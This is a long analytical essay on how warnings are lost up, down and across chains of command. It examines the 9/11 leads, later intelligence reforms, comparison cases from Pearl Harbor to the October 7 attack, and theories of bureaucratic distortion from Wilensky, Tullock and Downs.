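On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters about what he called an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" at aviation schools in Arizona. He suspected that bin Ladin was coordinating an effort to send students to such schools. He asked headquarters to list the country's civil aviation schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies, and seek authority to obtain visa information on applicants.

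Williams addressed the memo to two agents in New York and six people at headquarters, including the managers of the FBI's bin Ladin and radical fundamentalist units. No manager at headquarters saw it before September 11. Headquarters staff forwarded it to one other field office, Portland, because one of Williams's suspects was connected to a case there. The New York office did not act on it. Williams told Congress he had realised it would probably go to "the bottom of the pile", because it was long-term analysis about terrorism, which was the bureau's lowest priority. According to Zegart, he also did not know that the FBI had already issued several reports raising similar concerns, since it had no convenient database to search for them.

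This is a simple case of upward loss. Williams asked FBI headquarters for decisions that he could not make himself, and nobody with the authority to make them read his request. The CIA never received the memo either, but that horizontal failure followed from the vertical one, because Williams had asked headquarters to raise the matter with other agencies.

### Moussaoui

Five weeks later the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, the French flight student. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account, and he became agitated when an agent asked about his religious beliefs. The agent suspected he was planning a hijacking. His arrest for overstaying his visa ended the flying lessons, but the agents also wanted to search his laptop.

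Headquarters thought there was too little evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant. A warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act instead required probable cause that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power. French officials linked him to a Chechen rebel leader, but headquarters did not think this was enough, and its lawyers declined to apply. The Joint Inquiry found that headquarters and Minneapolis had both misunderstood the legal standard, and that Minneapolis wasted its effort trying to tie the Chechens to al Qaeda.

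An agent at headquarters complained that Minneapolis had worded its request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor said he had done so intentionally, because he wanted to stop somebody from flying an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent dismissed the idea and said nobody had yet established whether Moussaoui was a terrorist.

Taken alone, that exchange is an example of non-response, since the headquarters agent heard the warning and rejected it. But the case was mostly an upward loss inside the FBI, because he ranked far below the people who set the bureau's priorities, and they heard almost nothing about it. Pickard, the acting director, and Dale Watson, the head of counterterrorism, did not know about the case. Michael Rolince, who ran the international terrorism section under Watson, heard of it in two hallway conversations, and only because Minneapolis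 might call him to complain. Nobody called him. The acting head of the Minneapolis office spoke to Rolince's subordinates on August 27 but declined to take the case above them.

Headquarters also weakened the warning it passed to other agencies. On September 4 it sent the CIA, the FAA and four others a summary that omitted the case agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft. It told Minneapolis not to give the FAA the agent's fuller report. The supervisor there sent the agent to the local FAA office to supply the missing details, but the FAA seems to have taken no action.

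On August 23, CIA Director George Tenet received a briefing on Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". It covered the 747, the cash payment, his interest in the doors not opening in flight, and his wish to fly a simulated route from London to New York. Tenet learned of the FBI's investigation weeks before the FBI's own head of counterterrorism did. By August 24 the Minneapolis agent had contacted a CIA desk officer, and that day the CIA sent a cable to London and Paris describing Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker".

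Tenet told the Commission that he saw no connection to al Qaeda at the time. He could also reasonably have assumed that the FBI's leaders knew about their own case, though asking Pickard would have shown that they did not. Tenet's failure to raise the case with Pickard was a horizontal failure at the top, since neither man commanded the other. He also did not tell the White House, which was a vertical failure because he answered to the president and took part in the president's briefings from August 31.

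### Mukhtar

Khalid Sheikh Mohammed (KSM) planned the September 11 attacks. By 2001 the United States had indicted him for an earlier plot against airliners, but American officials considered him a freelance terrorist, so the CIA's bin Ladin unit was not responsible for him. A branch that tracked down fugitives had been responsible for him since 1997. Its staff tried to locate him, but nobody had the job of working out what he was doing.

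The CIA received reports about KSM under several names. In September 2000 a source described a "Khalid al-Shaykh al-Ballushi" as a key al Qaeda lieutenant. The surname means "from Baluchistan", KSM's home region. The bin Ladin unit noticed this and asked for more information, but dropped the matter when none came. In April 2001 CIA analysts began studying a man called Mukhtar, an associate of Abu Zubaydah who seemed to be planning attacks. On June 12 the CIA reported that a "Khaled" was recruiting people to travel to the United States and meet colleagues already there. In July the source of that report picked out KSM's photograph. On August 28 a cable told the bin Ladin unit that KSM's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected this with the reports from the spring.

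These pieces were all inside the CIA, and the June report had gone to every American intelligence agency. No CIA branch commanded another, so the failure was horizontal, but nobody had refused to share anything.

### Where each lead stopped

The table applies the four questions from the start to the main pairs of people in each case.

| Lead | Who held it | Who needed it | Did one command the other? | What the recipient could have done | Failure |
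|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar and Hazmi: visa and travel | CIA bin Ladin unit | FBI | No | Looked for them in the United States from early 2000 | Horizontal |
| Mihdhar: June 11 meeting | Jane and Dave | *Cole* agents in New York | No | Started looking for Mihdhar before he returned | Horizontal |
| Mihdhar: August search | Jane and Mary | Senior FBI and CIA managers | Yes | Assigned experienced agents and set an urgent deadline | Upward loss |
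| Phoenix memo | Williams | Managers at FBI headquarters | Yes | Contacted flight schools and alerted other offices | Upward loss |
| Moussaoui | Minneapolis office | Watson and Pickard | Yes | Made the case a priority and pressed foreign services for help | Upward loss |
| Moussaoui | Tenet | Pickard | No | Asked his own staff about the case | Horizontal |
| KSM as Mukhtar | Analysts with the spring reports | Bin Ladin unit and the fugitives branch | No | Connected a known planner with the recruits going to America | Horizontal |

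### Why nobody connected the leads to the alarm

Jane knew that Mihdhar was in the country, and Tenet knew that al Qaeda was about to attack. Each needed the other's knowledge to judge the importance of their own. Without the threat reports, Jane treated Mihdhar as one more intelligence case, a man with a visa and possible links to an old bombing. The president received the threat reports without the names, so he had nobody to look for. His August 6 brief referred to about 70 FBI investigations but, as Zegart points out, left out Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's arrival and the Phoenix memo.

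Some officials knew about both the threat reports and one of the leads. John started his search because of the threat reports, and Tenet, who said the system was "blinking red" that summer, was told about Moussaoui in detail. Neither connected the two. One reason, according to the Commission, is that foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats overseas while domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of sleeper cells at home, so nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

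Another reason is that nobody had decided in advance what to look for. The Commission faulted the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for never analysing how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. If its analysts had tried, they would soon have noticed that al Qaeda needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and flight training would have become an obvious warning sign. Williams's memo and Moussaoui's arrest would then have stood out. The Center set up a branch for this kind of long-range analysis in July 2001, but its chief did not start work until September 10.

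### What the leads could have achieved

The Commission thought it unlikely that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on the watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to get into the country. Watching the two men inside the United States might have achieved more, if the FBI had been patient and not lost track of them.

The Commission was somewhat more hopeful about the August search. It believed that agents might have found the two men with more resources and a very different approach, though they would have needed luck as well as skill. Many FBI witnesses said that even if agents had found the men, they could only have followed them onto the planes. The Commission disagreed, because the government could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case. Detaining them might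 have been enough to derail the plan.

The Phoenix memo was a weaker lead than its later fame suggests. Williams feared explosives on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and the Commission did not believe prompt action on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot. Acting on them might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously a month later.

Moussaoui might have led investigators to the centre of the plot, since he had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, one of its organisers. The Commission thought that a maximum effort could "conceivably" have exposed this link, but only with quick and substantial help from the German government. The same difficulty applied to KSM, who had communicated with a telephone that Binalshibh used. More simply, publicity about Moussaoui's arrest and a hijacking threat might have disrupted the plan.

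The Commission judged that either of two pieces of information, both obtained only after the attacks, would have broken the deadlock over Moussaoui's laptop. The first came from Ahmed Ressam, the would-be Los Angeles airport bomber, who recognised Moussaoui from al Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan. Ressam was already cooperating with American investigators before the attacks, but nobody had asked him about Moussaoui. The second came from the British government, which learned on September 13, after giving the case a higher priority, that Moussaoui had attended a camp.

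### Counting the missed opportunities

The Commission listed ten "operational opportunities" to disrupt the plot. Zegart counted 23, of which the CIA missed 11 and the FBI 12. Of the CIA's 11, she classed one as a failure to track, in Bangkok, three as failures to watchlist, four as failures to share information and three as failures of analysis. Of the FBI's 12, she counted one in the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi, two involving the Phoenix memo and two involving Moussaoui. She classed the other seven as occasions when the bureau could have asked its offices what they knew or combined the information it had.

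Zegart did not classify the failures on her list by direction, but the CIA's seven failures of watchlisting and sharing were all horizontal, while more than half of the FBI's failures were vertical. The vertical failures include Pickard's July calls to the field offices, in which information was lost on its way down, and the memo that no manager read.

The total of 23 is open to question because Moussaoui's arrest appears on both agencies' lists and Zegart counts the neglect of the Phoenix memo as more than one opportunity. The Commission's list of ten opportunities does not include the memo. Zegart also argues that the CIA's failure to use any of its chances is a sign that something was fundamentally broken. That argument is weak, because every chance to stop a plot that succeeded was necessarily missed. A fair failure rate would also count the plots that the agencies stopped.

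Her main argument does not depend on the number. She argues that the agencies' structure, culture and career incentives made such mistakes likely, whoever held the job. *Blaming the bureaucrats first*, a review in The Hill, objects that this leaves open whether individual accountability matters at all. The objection has some force for Dave, who could have answered the agents' questions or found someone who was allowed to, but less for Jane, who asked for legal advice and made the same mistake as everyone else.

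A more general objection is that these leads look important only in hindsight. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic version of this argument about Pearl Harbor, where true signals were hard to pick out from the noise. Zegart replies that the CIA recognised at the time that the Kuala Lumpur meeting was important, sent regular updates on it to the heads of the CIA and the FBI, and then lost track of the men. Her reply is convincing for Mihdhar and Hazmi, but less so for the Phoenix memo, because no manager had a chance to recognise its importance.

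Zegart defended herself against the charge of hindsight in a 2007 law blog post by pointing to 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that expert bodies had made in the decade before the attacks. In her book she reports that the government fully implemented 35 of them and took no action on 268. People clearly knew about the weaknesses beforehand, though this doesn't show that fixing them would have caught these hijackers.

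### Would wider sharing have helped?

The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. It wanted the government to pool intelligence and use it to plan joint operations and assign responsibility for them. As evidence that wide sharing could work, it cited the weeks around the millennium, when the FBI and the intelligence agencies passed information about terrorism to people who normally saw none of it, including local police and airport managers.

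The millennium alert is limited evidence in favor of sharing information. The public was already nervous about computer failures, and Ressam's arrest with explosives was front-page news, so officials had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The CIA also learned of Mihdhar's visa during the alert and did not tell the FBI, even though agencies were sharing information as freely as they ever did.

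Congress adopted many of the Commission's proposals in December 2004. The new law created a director of national intelligence with considerable powers over the budgets and staff of all the agencies, separated that job from the leadership of the CIA, and provided for a manager to develop information sharing. The CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform*, a participant's account, says that the basic questions behind the law were how much central managerial authority the government needed and where to put it. Neither question directly addresses why Dave did not speak up in New York.

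Joshua Rovner and Austin Long objected that the reforms did not match the causes of the failure. They criticised the Commission in *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner 2005) and then Zegart in an exchange with her, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long 2006). In the exchange they argue that she assumes, without justification, that a new threat requires a new organisation, and that she favours centralisation whatever the circumstances. They also say that the intelligence agencies gave accurate strategic warning of the terrorist threat and good tactical warning of the attacks, so September 11 was "a national failure" and not an intelligence failure. If they are right, reorganising the agencies would do little about leaders who had the warning and did not act. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner likewise thought the Commission had exaggerated the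 benefits of central control.

Rovner and Long are right about the general alarm, which reached the president repeatedly. Their claim about tactical warning is much harder to accept, because the agencies had names, a visa record and a flight student in custody, and failed to get this information to the people who could use it. A Hoover Institution commentary defends the 2004 law on other grounds. It says the law's biggest reforms did not necessarily follow from the lessons of September 11, but the country needed some of them anyway. That may be so, but this defense concedes most of the objection to the law.

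A better reply is that sharing and centralisation are different remedies, and the objection applies mainly to centralisation. Sharing addresses a cause that the Commission documented. If the CIA had told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000, the bureau could have started looking for him then. Sharing can also get around a blocked chain of command. Agents in Minneapolis could not persuade FBI headquarters, but headquarters would have found it hard to dismiss Ressam's identification of Moussaoui, obtained through another part of the FBI.

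Sharing would have done less for the other two leads. Williams did share his memo, with eight people in two cities, and the CIA units already had, or could get, the reports they needed to identify Mukhtar. More circulation would also have meant more reading for staff whom the Commission described as "drowning in information". Both leads needed someone with the job of reading the material and the authority to act on it. The Commission also asked for this when it called for clear responsibility for each case, but such responsibility is harder to legislate for than a new director or a shared database. The National Interest's *Blame Game at the CIA* quotes Zegart making a similar complaint about reform in general, that it tends to be "long on structure, short on culture".

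## What inquiries into other disasters found

September 11 involved both kinds of failure, so on its own it can't show which kind more often explains a lost warning. Investigators have studied many other disasters that somebody foresaw, and five of them allow a comparison.

### Pearl Harbor

In 1941 the United States could read Japan's diplomatic code and usually knew what Japan's diplomats would do next. But the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7 still surprised the fleet and killed about 2,400 Americans. The first official inquiry took less than seven weeks and accused the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, of dereliction of duty. In 1946 a congressional committee reduced the charge to errors of judgement and assigned some of the blame to Washington.

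Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the standard study of the attack, moved the argument away from individual blame. She used "signal" for a clue to what the enemy will do, and "noise" for the irrelevant, confusing or false information around it. In her account, Washington had plenty of signals but also a great deal of noise, including good evidence that Japan was about to attack in Southeast Asia, which it also did.

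Noise explains why analysts in Washington didn't predict the target, but it doesn't explain as well why Hawaii was so badly prepared. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Officers in Washington read the message in October and never sent it to Kimmel or Short. On November 27 Washington did warn both men that war might be close. Short replied that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and nobody told him this wasn't enough. Both episodes are examples of downward loss, and the exchange with Short resembles Clarke's meeting with the domestic agencies in July 2001.

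There was a horizontal failure in Hawaii as well. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army's radar was fully in operation. The economist Thomas Schelling may have had this in mind in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he lists dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the causes of surprise.

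An essay from the Hoover Institution (2012) argues that Wohlstetter's idea has led investigators to count signals when they should have asked what organisations did with them. Its main example is Cuba in 1962, where agents and refugees had given the CIA 3,500 reports of missiles before American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there. A presidential advisory board later judged 35 of the reports to be genuine. CIA rules required analysts to check such reports against aerial photographs. The analysts misread this as a ban on publishing anything that photographs had not confirmed, so they kept the subject out of the president's daily intelligence summary, much as FBI staff later misread the wall. The example is a good one, but with only one genuine report in a hundred, noise was still a problem, and it is easy to see why the CIA wanted photographs.

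### The Yom Kippur attack

Israeli military intelligence had watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies gather for weeks before they attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, mainly blamed the analysts' fixed idea of what Egypt would do, which Israelis call the "conception". According to *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024), analysts assumed that Egypt would go to war only to regain all the territory it had lost in 1967. Egypt could not do that, so they concluded that it would not attack.

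The commission also found a clear case of a warning that was lost on its way up the chain of command. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote on October 1 and October 3 that Egypt's large military exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the reports on to headquarters. The commission recommended removing the superior from intelligence work, along with two others and Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence.

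Siman-Tov's reports would probably not have changed much even if they had arrived. Zeira already knew about the troops on the border and the sudden departure of Soviet advisers' families from Egypt and Syria, and on October 5 he still told ministers that war was unlikely. The commission's evidence therefore supports its emphasis on the conception. The more damaging failure to pass warning upward was Zeira's, because he turned strong evidence of war into a reassuring estimate for the ministers.

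### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that a rubber O-ring should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because cold might stiffen the rubber. Managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

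The presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch had not heard of Thiokol's original written advice, the engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent trouble with the joint. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. The evidence supports this account for the night of January 27, which is about as clear a case of upward loss as any inquiry has documented.

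A House committee reviewed the same evidence later that year and rejected poor communication as the underlying problem. It blamed years of bad technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractor, and noted that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management. Engineers had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings in August 1985. The two findings are compatible. Managers knew about the joint for years and kept flying, which is non-response, and by the night before the launch, middle managers were treating an objection to it as something they could settle themselves. The House committee's explanation is more fundamental, because better communication on January 27 would have postponed one launch but left the joint unchanged.

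### The Christmas Day bomber and the case against sharing

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with explosives sewn into his underwear, but they failed to detonate properly. In November, his father had gone to the American embassy in Nigeria and said he feared his son had fallen in with extremists in Yemen. American intelligence had separately picked up talk of an al Qaeda plot involving a Nigerian. Officials entered Abdulmutallab in the central terrorism database but did not put him on the no-fly list. The State Department at first missed his valid American visa because somebody had misspelled his name.

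This was a good test of the changes made after 2001, which included a National Counterterrorism Center whose job was to combine such reports. The White House's review found that the analysts who needed the information had access to it but failed to put it together. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 separate failures and found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The failure was still horizontal, but more sharing would not have fixed it, just as it would not have fixed the CIA's failure to identify Mukhtar. The reforms had given analysts access to each other's information without making anyone responsible for following up a lead like the father's.

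Sims and Gallucci (2010), in *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering*, went further a few weeks after the attempt. They argued that sharing can delay and garble information, and that it also buries the important report among others that look important. They wanted information to go straight to whoever makes the decision. An airline ticket agent might ignore a father's worry about his son, or a passenger who pays cash and has no luggage, but would probably stop a passenger if both applied. In their view, an ambassador or CIA station chief who trusts a source should therefore be able to flag a name for airlines and consular officers without first circulating it through the intelligence agencies.

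Sims and Gallucci are right that the analysts in Washington did not need more to read. But the ticket agent can act only if someone at the embassy shares the father's report with an airline, which is a horizontal transfer to a stranger in another organisation. Their actual objection is to pooling everything among analysts before anyone acts. Their shortcut also shares a weakness with the stovepiping before the Iraq war that Hersh described, because nobody checks the report on its way. That risk is acceptable for a bag search at an airport, though not for an invasion.

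### The Hamas attack of October 7, 2023

About 5,000 fighters from Gaza, led by the militant group Hamas, broke through Israel's border fence on October 7, 2023. They killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had found an outline of the plan in 2018 and a detailed version, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2022.

The army's account of what went wrong has changed considerably. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, quotes one of the inquiries the army released in February 2025, which found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That is very hard to believe. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, quotes an email that V., a noncommissioned officer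 in the signals intelligence unit 8200, sent shortly before the attack. V. had compared Hamas's exercises with the plan and told senior intelligence officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The women soldiers who watched the border on cameras had also been reporting the exercises for months.

In November 2025 a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, contradicted the earlier finding. According to Israel National News, the panel reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and concluded that units had collected high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if anyone had analysed it professionally. It also found that nobody had properly investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall. Fabian reported in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel* that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave another retired general, Roni Numa, two months to investigate this. Numa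 was still investigating in July 2026.

Testimony to Numa's panel describes a large loss of information on its way up the chain of command. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to build up its forces over the long term, and only two or three junior noncommissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in 2023, first heard of the plan after the war started, although he had run both military intelligence and Southern Command. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know that the army had found the core of it four years earlier. If they had known, they might have taken it more seriously and asked for more troops.

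Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's Operations Division, never received a briefing on the plan either. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that he learned of unusual activity in Gaza at 2:30 that morning, five hours after the first signs. His counterpart in Shin Bet, the domestic security service, called him before his own army did. Binder's ignorance is stranger because Yaron Finkelman, who held the same post in July 2022, had according to Zitun ordered preparations for a war based on Jericho Wall. Nobody made those preparations, which is an example of downward loss.

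V.'s own case is harder to classify. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, which calls her W., reports that the division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror, dismissed her warning as a "completely imaginary scenario" and put off discussing it until after a holiday. Amidror did not command V., so the chain-of-command test classes this as a failure between units. But V. had shared everything with him, and he had understood it. The vertical failure was that neither Amidror nor V.'s superiors took the warning to Halevi, who commanded them all.

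Some analysts blame poor information sharing between the Israeli agencies. The National Interest's *What Israel Can Learn from U.S. Intelligence Failures* points out that the ministry meant to coordinate them seldom did so, and recommends a body to combine their judgements. There were horizontal problems. For example, Shin Bet messages reached military intelligence over WhatsApp that night and went no further up. However, Wagner cites an Israeli television report that Shin Bet and the foreign intelligence service, Mossad, saw the same raw material as the army and independently reached the same conclusion, that Hamas was deterred. Halevi described the same consensus in The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* in November 2026. If the agencies had compared their conclusions, they would mostly have confirmed each other's mistake.

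One reform to intelligence sharing may even have made things worse. Wagner describes a leaked review by Unit 8200, which found that new technology had replaced the practice of pushing assessments on senior officers with a pooled system that analysts had to search. An analyst who did not know what to search for missed signs of unusual activity in Gaza. Wagner warns that someone may have chosen such leaks to draw attention from the politicians' failures to the army's, but this detail is too technical to give anyone much political advantage.

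After the Agranat Commission examined the failures of the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a "devil's advocate" department to argue against the prevailing view. An officer told Israeli television that by 2023 the department consisted of one person. A week before Hamas attacked that October, the department's head and the head of research warned the chief of military intelligence that Hamas had reasons to act, though they expected shootings and kidnappings. Their assessment circulated widely but had no effect.

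Hanauer and Connell argue that American agencies failed to connect the intelligence they had before September 11, whereas Israeli leaders were unwilling to see the connections that analysts had made for them. Later testimony supports the claim about the analysts. But the two generals best placed to reinforce the border never saw the connections, and much of the unwillingness was among the officers between them and the analysts.

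### Dahl's two conditions

Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, tried to find out why some warnings succeed and others fail. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared disasters with attacks that intelligence helped defeat. His best-known pair is Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. Before Midway, codebreakers in Hawaii worked out where the Japanese fleet was going and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his aircraft carriers to meet it.

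Dahl concluded that prevention requires a specific, tactical warning and a receptive decision-maker, one who believes in the threat and trusts the people reporting it. Dahl also found that broad strategic warnings are usually available before a disaster but seldom lead anyone to act. These findings go against the common complaint that agencies lack imagination and a grasp of the big picture.

His theory fits the summer of 2001 well, since the warnings that reached the president were general and the specific leads stayed at lower levels. It also fits October 7, when, according to Wagner, the warnings were specific enough to justify a higher state of readiness but the people who received them were unreceptive. Calling V.'s email specific is a slight stretch, because it described the method and the targets but gave no date. Wagner cites a television report that a Shin Bet source had supplied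 the date two months earlier. Shin Bet had dismissed the information because the source was new and untested.

Wagner objects that Dahl's theory puts too heavy a demand on intelligence services. He asks why the result should be called an intelligence failure if leaders will not listen, and thinks the label suits politicians too well. Receptiveness is also hard to observe except through what leaders do. If the only evidence that Nimitz was receptive is that he acted, the theory nearly reduces to the claim that leaders act on warnings when they are inclined to. Dahl partly avoids this problem by looking for belief and trust that existed beforehand, but these are easier to find once the historian knows how the battle ended.

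In The Cipher Brief, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer gives some reasons why organisations are unreceptive to warnings. He says that a leader who acts on a false alarm takes the blame personally, whereas the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across the whole institution, and that in most organisations nobody has the job of turning a warning into a decision. He also says that the corporate intelligence team he led predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and that his company moved its people in time. This is his own account of his success, and moving staff is a much smaller commitment than imposing sanctions or going to war, which may be why the company found it easier to act than governments did.

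### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries examine disasters, so their findings don't show how often organisations lose warnings without any harm, or how often a junior person's alarming theory turns out to be wrong. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had made the same error of looking only at failures. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers and engineers compared the temperatures of the flights that had come back with damaged O-rings, and saw no clear pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. All four launches below 65 degrees had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty in warmer weather.

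Luck also affects what counts as a failure. Historians usually treat the Cuban missile crisis as an intelligence success, because the CIA found the missiles before they were ready to fire. The Hoover Institution essay points out that four formal estimates that year had played down the chance of a Soviet military base on the island. If the photographs had come a few weeks later, a commission might have investigated the same agencies and condemned the same work. Dahl's use of successes only partly solves this problem, since officials like to publicise the plots they stop, and some plots fall apart without anyone noticing.

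Hindsight distorts the evidence inside each case as well. Wohlstetter compared the historian to a reader of detective stories "who turns to the last page first" and then finds the clues easy to spot. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told different groups different endings. He then asked them to judge how likely each ending had been, as if they did not know the outcome. People still generally rated the ending they had heard as more likely than did people who had heard none.

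The night before October 7 shows how hard it is to correct for this. Shin Bet noticed that Hamas operatives had activated Israeli SIM cards, but agents dismissed the sign because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before and nothing had followed (Michigan Public, 2025). Their reasoning was sensible if the earlier activation was a false alarm. But Zitun reports that Hamas had first planned to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022, though Ynetnews' later account puts the first attempt that spring. If the autumn date is correct, the earlier activation may have been a real sign of an attack that Hamas called off, in which case the agents dismissed the second warning because they had not recognized the first.

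Wagner would deal with hindsight by judging intelligence services on their methods. He calls a case an intelligence failure if different analysts or procedures might have changed the result, but probably not if different leaders or policies would have. This is fairer to the analysts, but it requires clear professional standards, and he admits that Israeli military intelligence may have lacked standards clear enough to apply.

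Inquiries also tend to find faults they can recommend remedies for. A commission can propose a new office, a database or a reporting rule, but it can do little to make future commanders believe their subordinates' warnings. The Rogers Commission called for better communication, and the 9/11 Commission called for more information sharing. The Agranat Commission recommended reorganising intelligence assessment and cleared the prime minister and the defence minister of direct responsibility.

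An inquiry's mandate also limits what it can find. Turgeman's panel did not examine the army's dealings with politicians or other agencies, and Numa's covers only military officials. Neither could have established that Shin Bet withheld information or that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ignored a warning, though he reportedly heard about the 2018 version of the plan. The October 7 evidence points mainly to vertical failure inside the army partly because that is where investigators looked. Netanyahu has refused to set up an independent state commission. Zamir, who received Turgeman's findings, said that a wider investigation still had to examine the "inter-organizational and inter-hierarchical interfaces".

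## Models of how information is lost between ranks and between units

Inquiries work backwards from a disaster, whereas theorists of organisations start from assumptions about how people behave at work and derive which structures will lose information. Their models apply equally to organisations that have never had a disaster, but are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Wilensky's three sources of distortion

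The sociologist Harold Wilensky's classic *Organizational Intelligence* (1967) traced failures to hierarchy, specialisation and centralisation, though he thought that large organisations needed all three. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence* (2010), a blog post, quotes his warning that even after the most drastic reorganisation "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree".

Hierarchy distorts information because information affects careers. In his contribution to *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Wilensky says that subordinates have an obvious motive to make reports look better when their superiors will use them to judge their work. They also have the opportunity, because they often know the work better than their superiors do. Machinists in some factories invented faster cutting tools and hid them from managers to keep control of their pace. Superiors can also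 protect their authority by not listening to experts. Wilensky thought the worst shape was a tall pyramid with few places at the top, where some people stop trying to find anything out and the ambitious pass on only what helps them.

Specialisation produces horizontal failures because staff become loyal to their department and hoard information that might help a rival one. Wilensky suspected that this did more damage than hierarchy, though he did not measure the damage. He also saw a benefit in rivalry, because competing departments can give a leader opposing cases to choose between, unless a committee makes them agree first.

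Centralisation leaves analysis to a few overloaded officials far from events. It also encourages agreed estimates that hide disagreement. Many Americans blamed Pearl Harbor on the lack of a central intelligence agency. The country then built one, but Wilensky pointed out that intelligence agencies later misled two presidents about Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Vietnam. This supports Rovner and Long's later doubts about centralising American intelligence after September 11.

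Wilensky was most confident that failure becomes more likely as more ranks and units take part in a decision. He expected urgency to help, because people in a hurry pay less attention to rank. President Kennedy's advisers planned the failed Bay of Pigs invasion slowly and deferentially, but argued as equals during the Cuban missile crisis. Wilensky added that this effect may fade once crises become routine, which might partly explain why months of alarm in 2001 changed so little inside the United States.

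### Tullock and Downs on loss at each rank

The economist Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the American foreign service before he wrote *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He compared communication in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which a message changes as each player repeats it. According to Haeffele and Hobson, writing for Econlib, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and also increases with the complexity of the message.

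Tullock's other argument was about incentives. A government office has no profits to show who is doing well, so supervisors tend to reward people who agree with them. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, applies this to the two-page intelligence memo that reaches a president. The memo is useful only if everyone who helped to condense it had a reason to pass on the truth, but their careers depended on pleasing the person above. Flattery is a worse problem than mishearing because it pushes every summary in the same direction, while random errors sometimes cancel out.

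Anthony Downs, another economist, developed this point in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs 1964), an earlier paper for the research institute RAND that lists his main hypotheses, argues that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that the distortions often accumulate from rank to rank. The picture that reaches the top can therefore be too optimistic and too close to what leaders already believed. Laboratory experiments also find that people hold back bad news.

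Downs thought officials distort orders in the same way on the way down, each interpreting them to suit himself or his section. In a tall hierarchy, what junior staff do may have little to do with what the leaders want. His remedy was to give leaders duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle ranks. Without these, which look wasteful, leaders cannot tell how much the official channel distorts information.

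He also divided officials into types. Climbers want promotion, conservers want security, and zealots are devoted to a narrow cause. Zealots therefore seem the most likely to press an unwelcome warning, but they are also the easiest to dismiss, because their superiors expect them to press their cause whatever the evidence.

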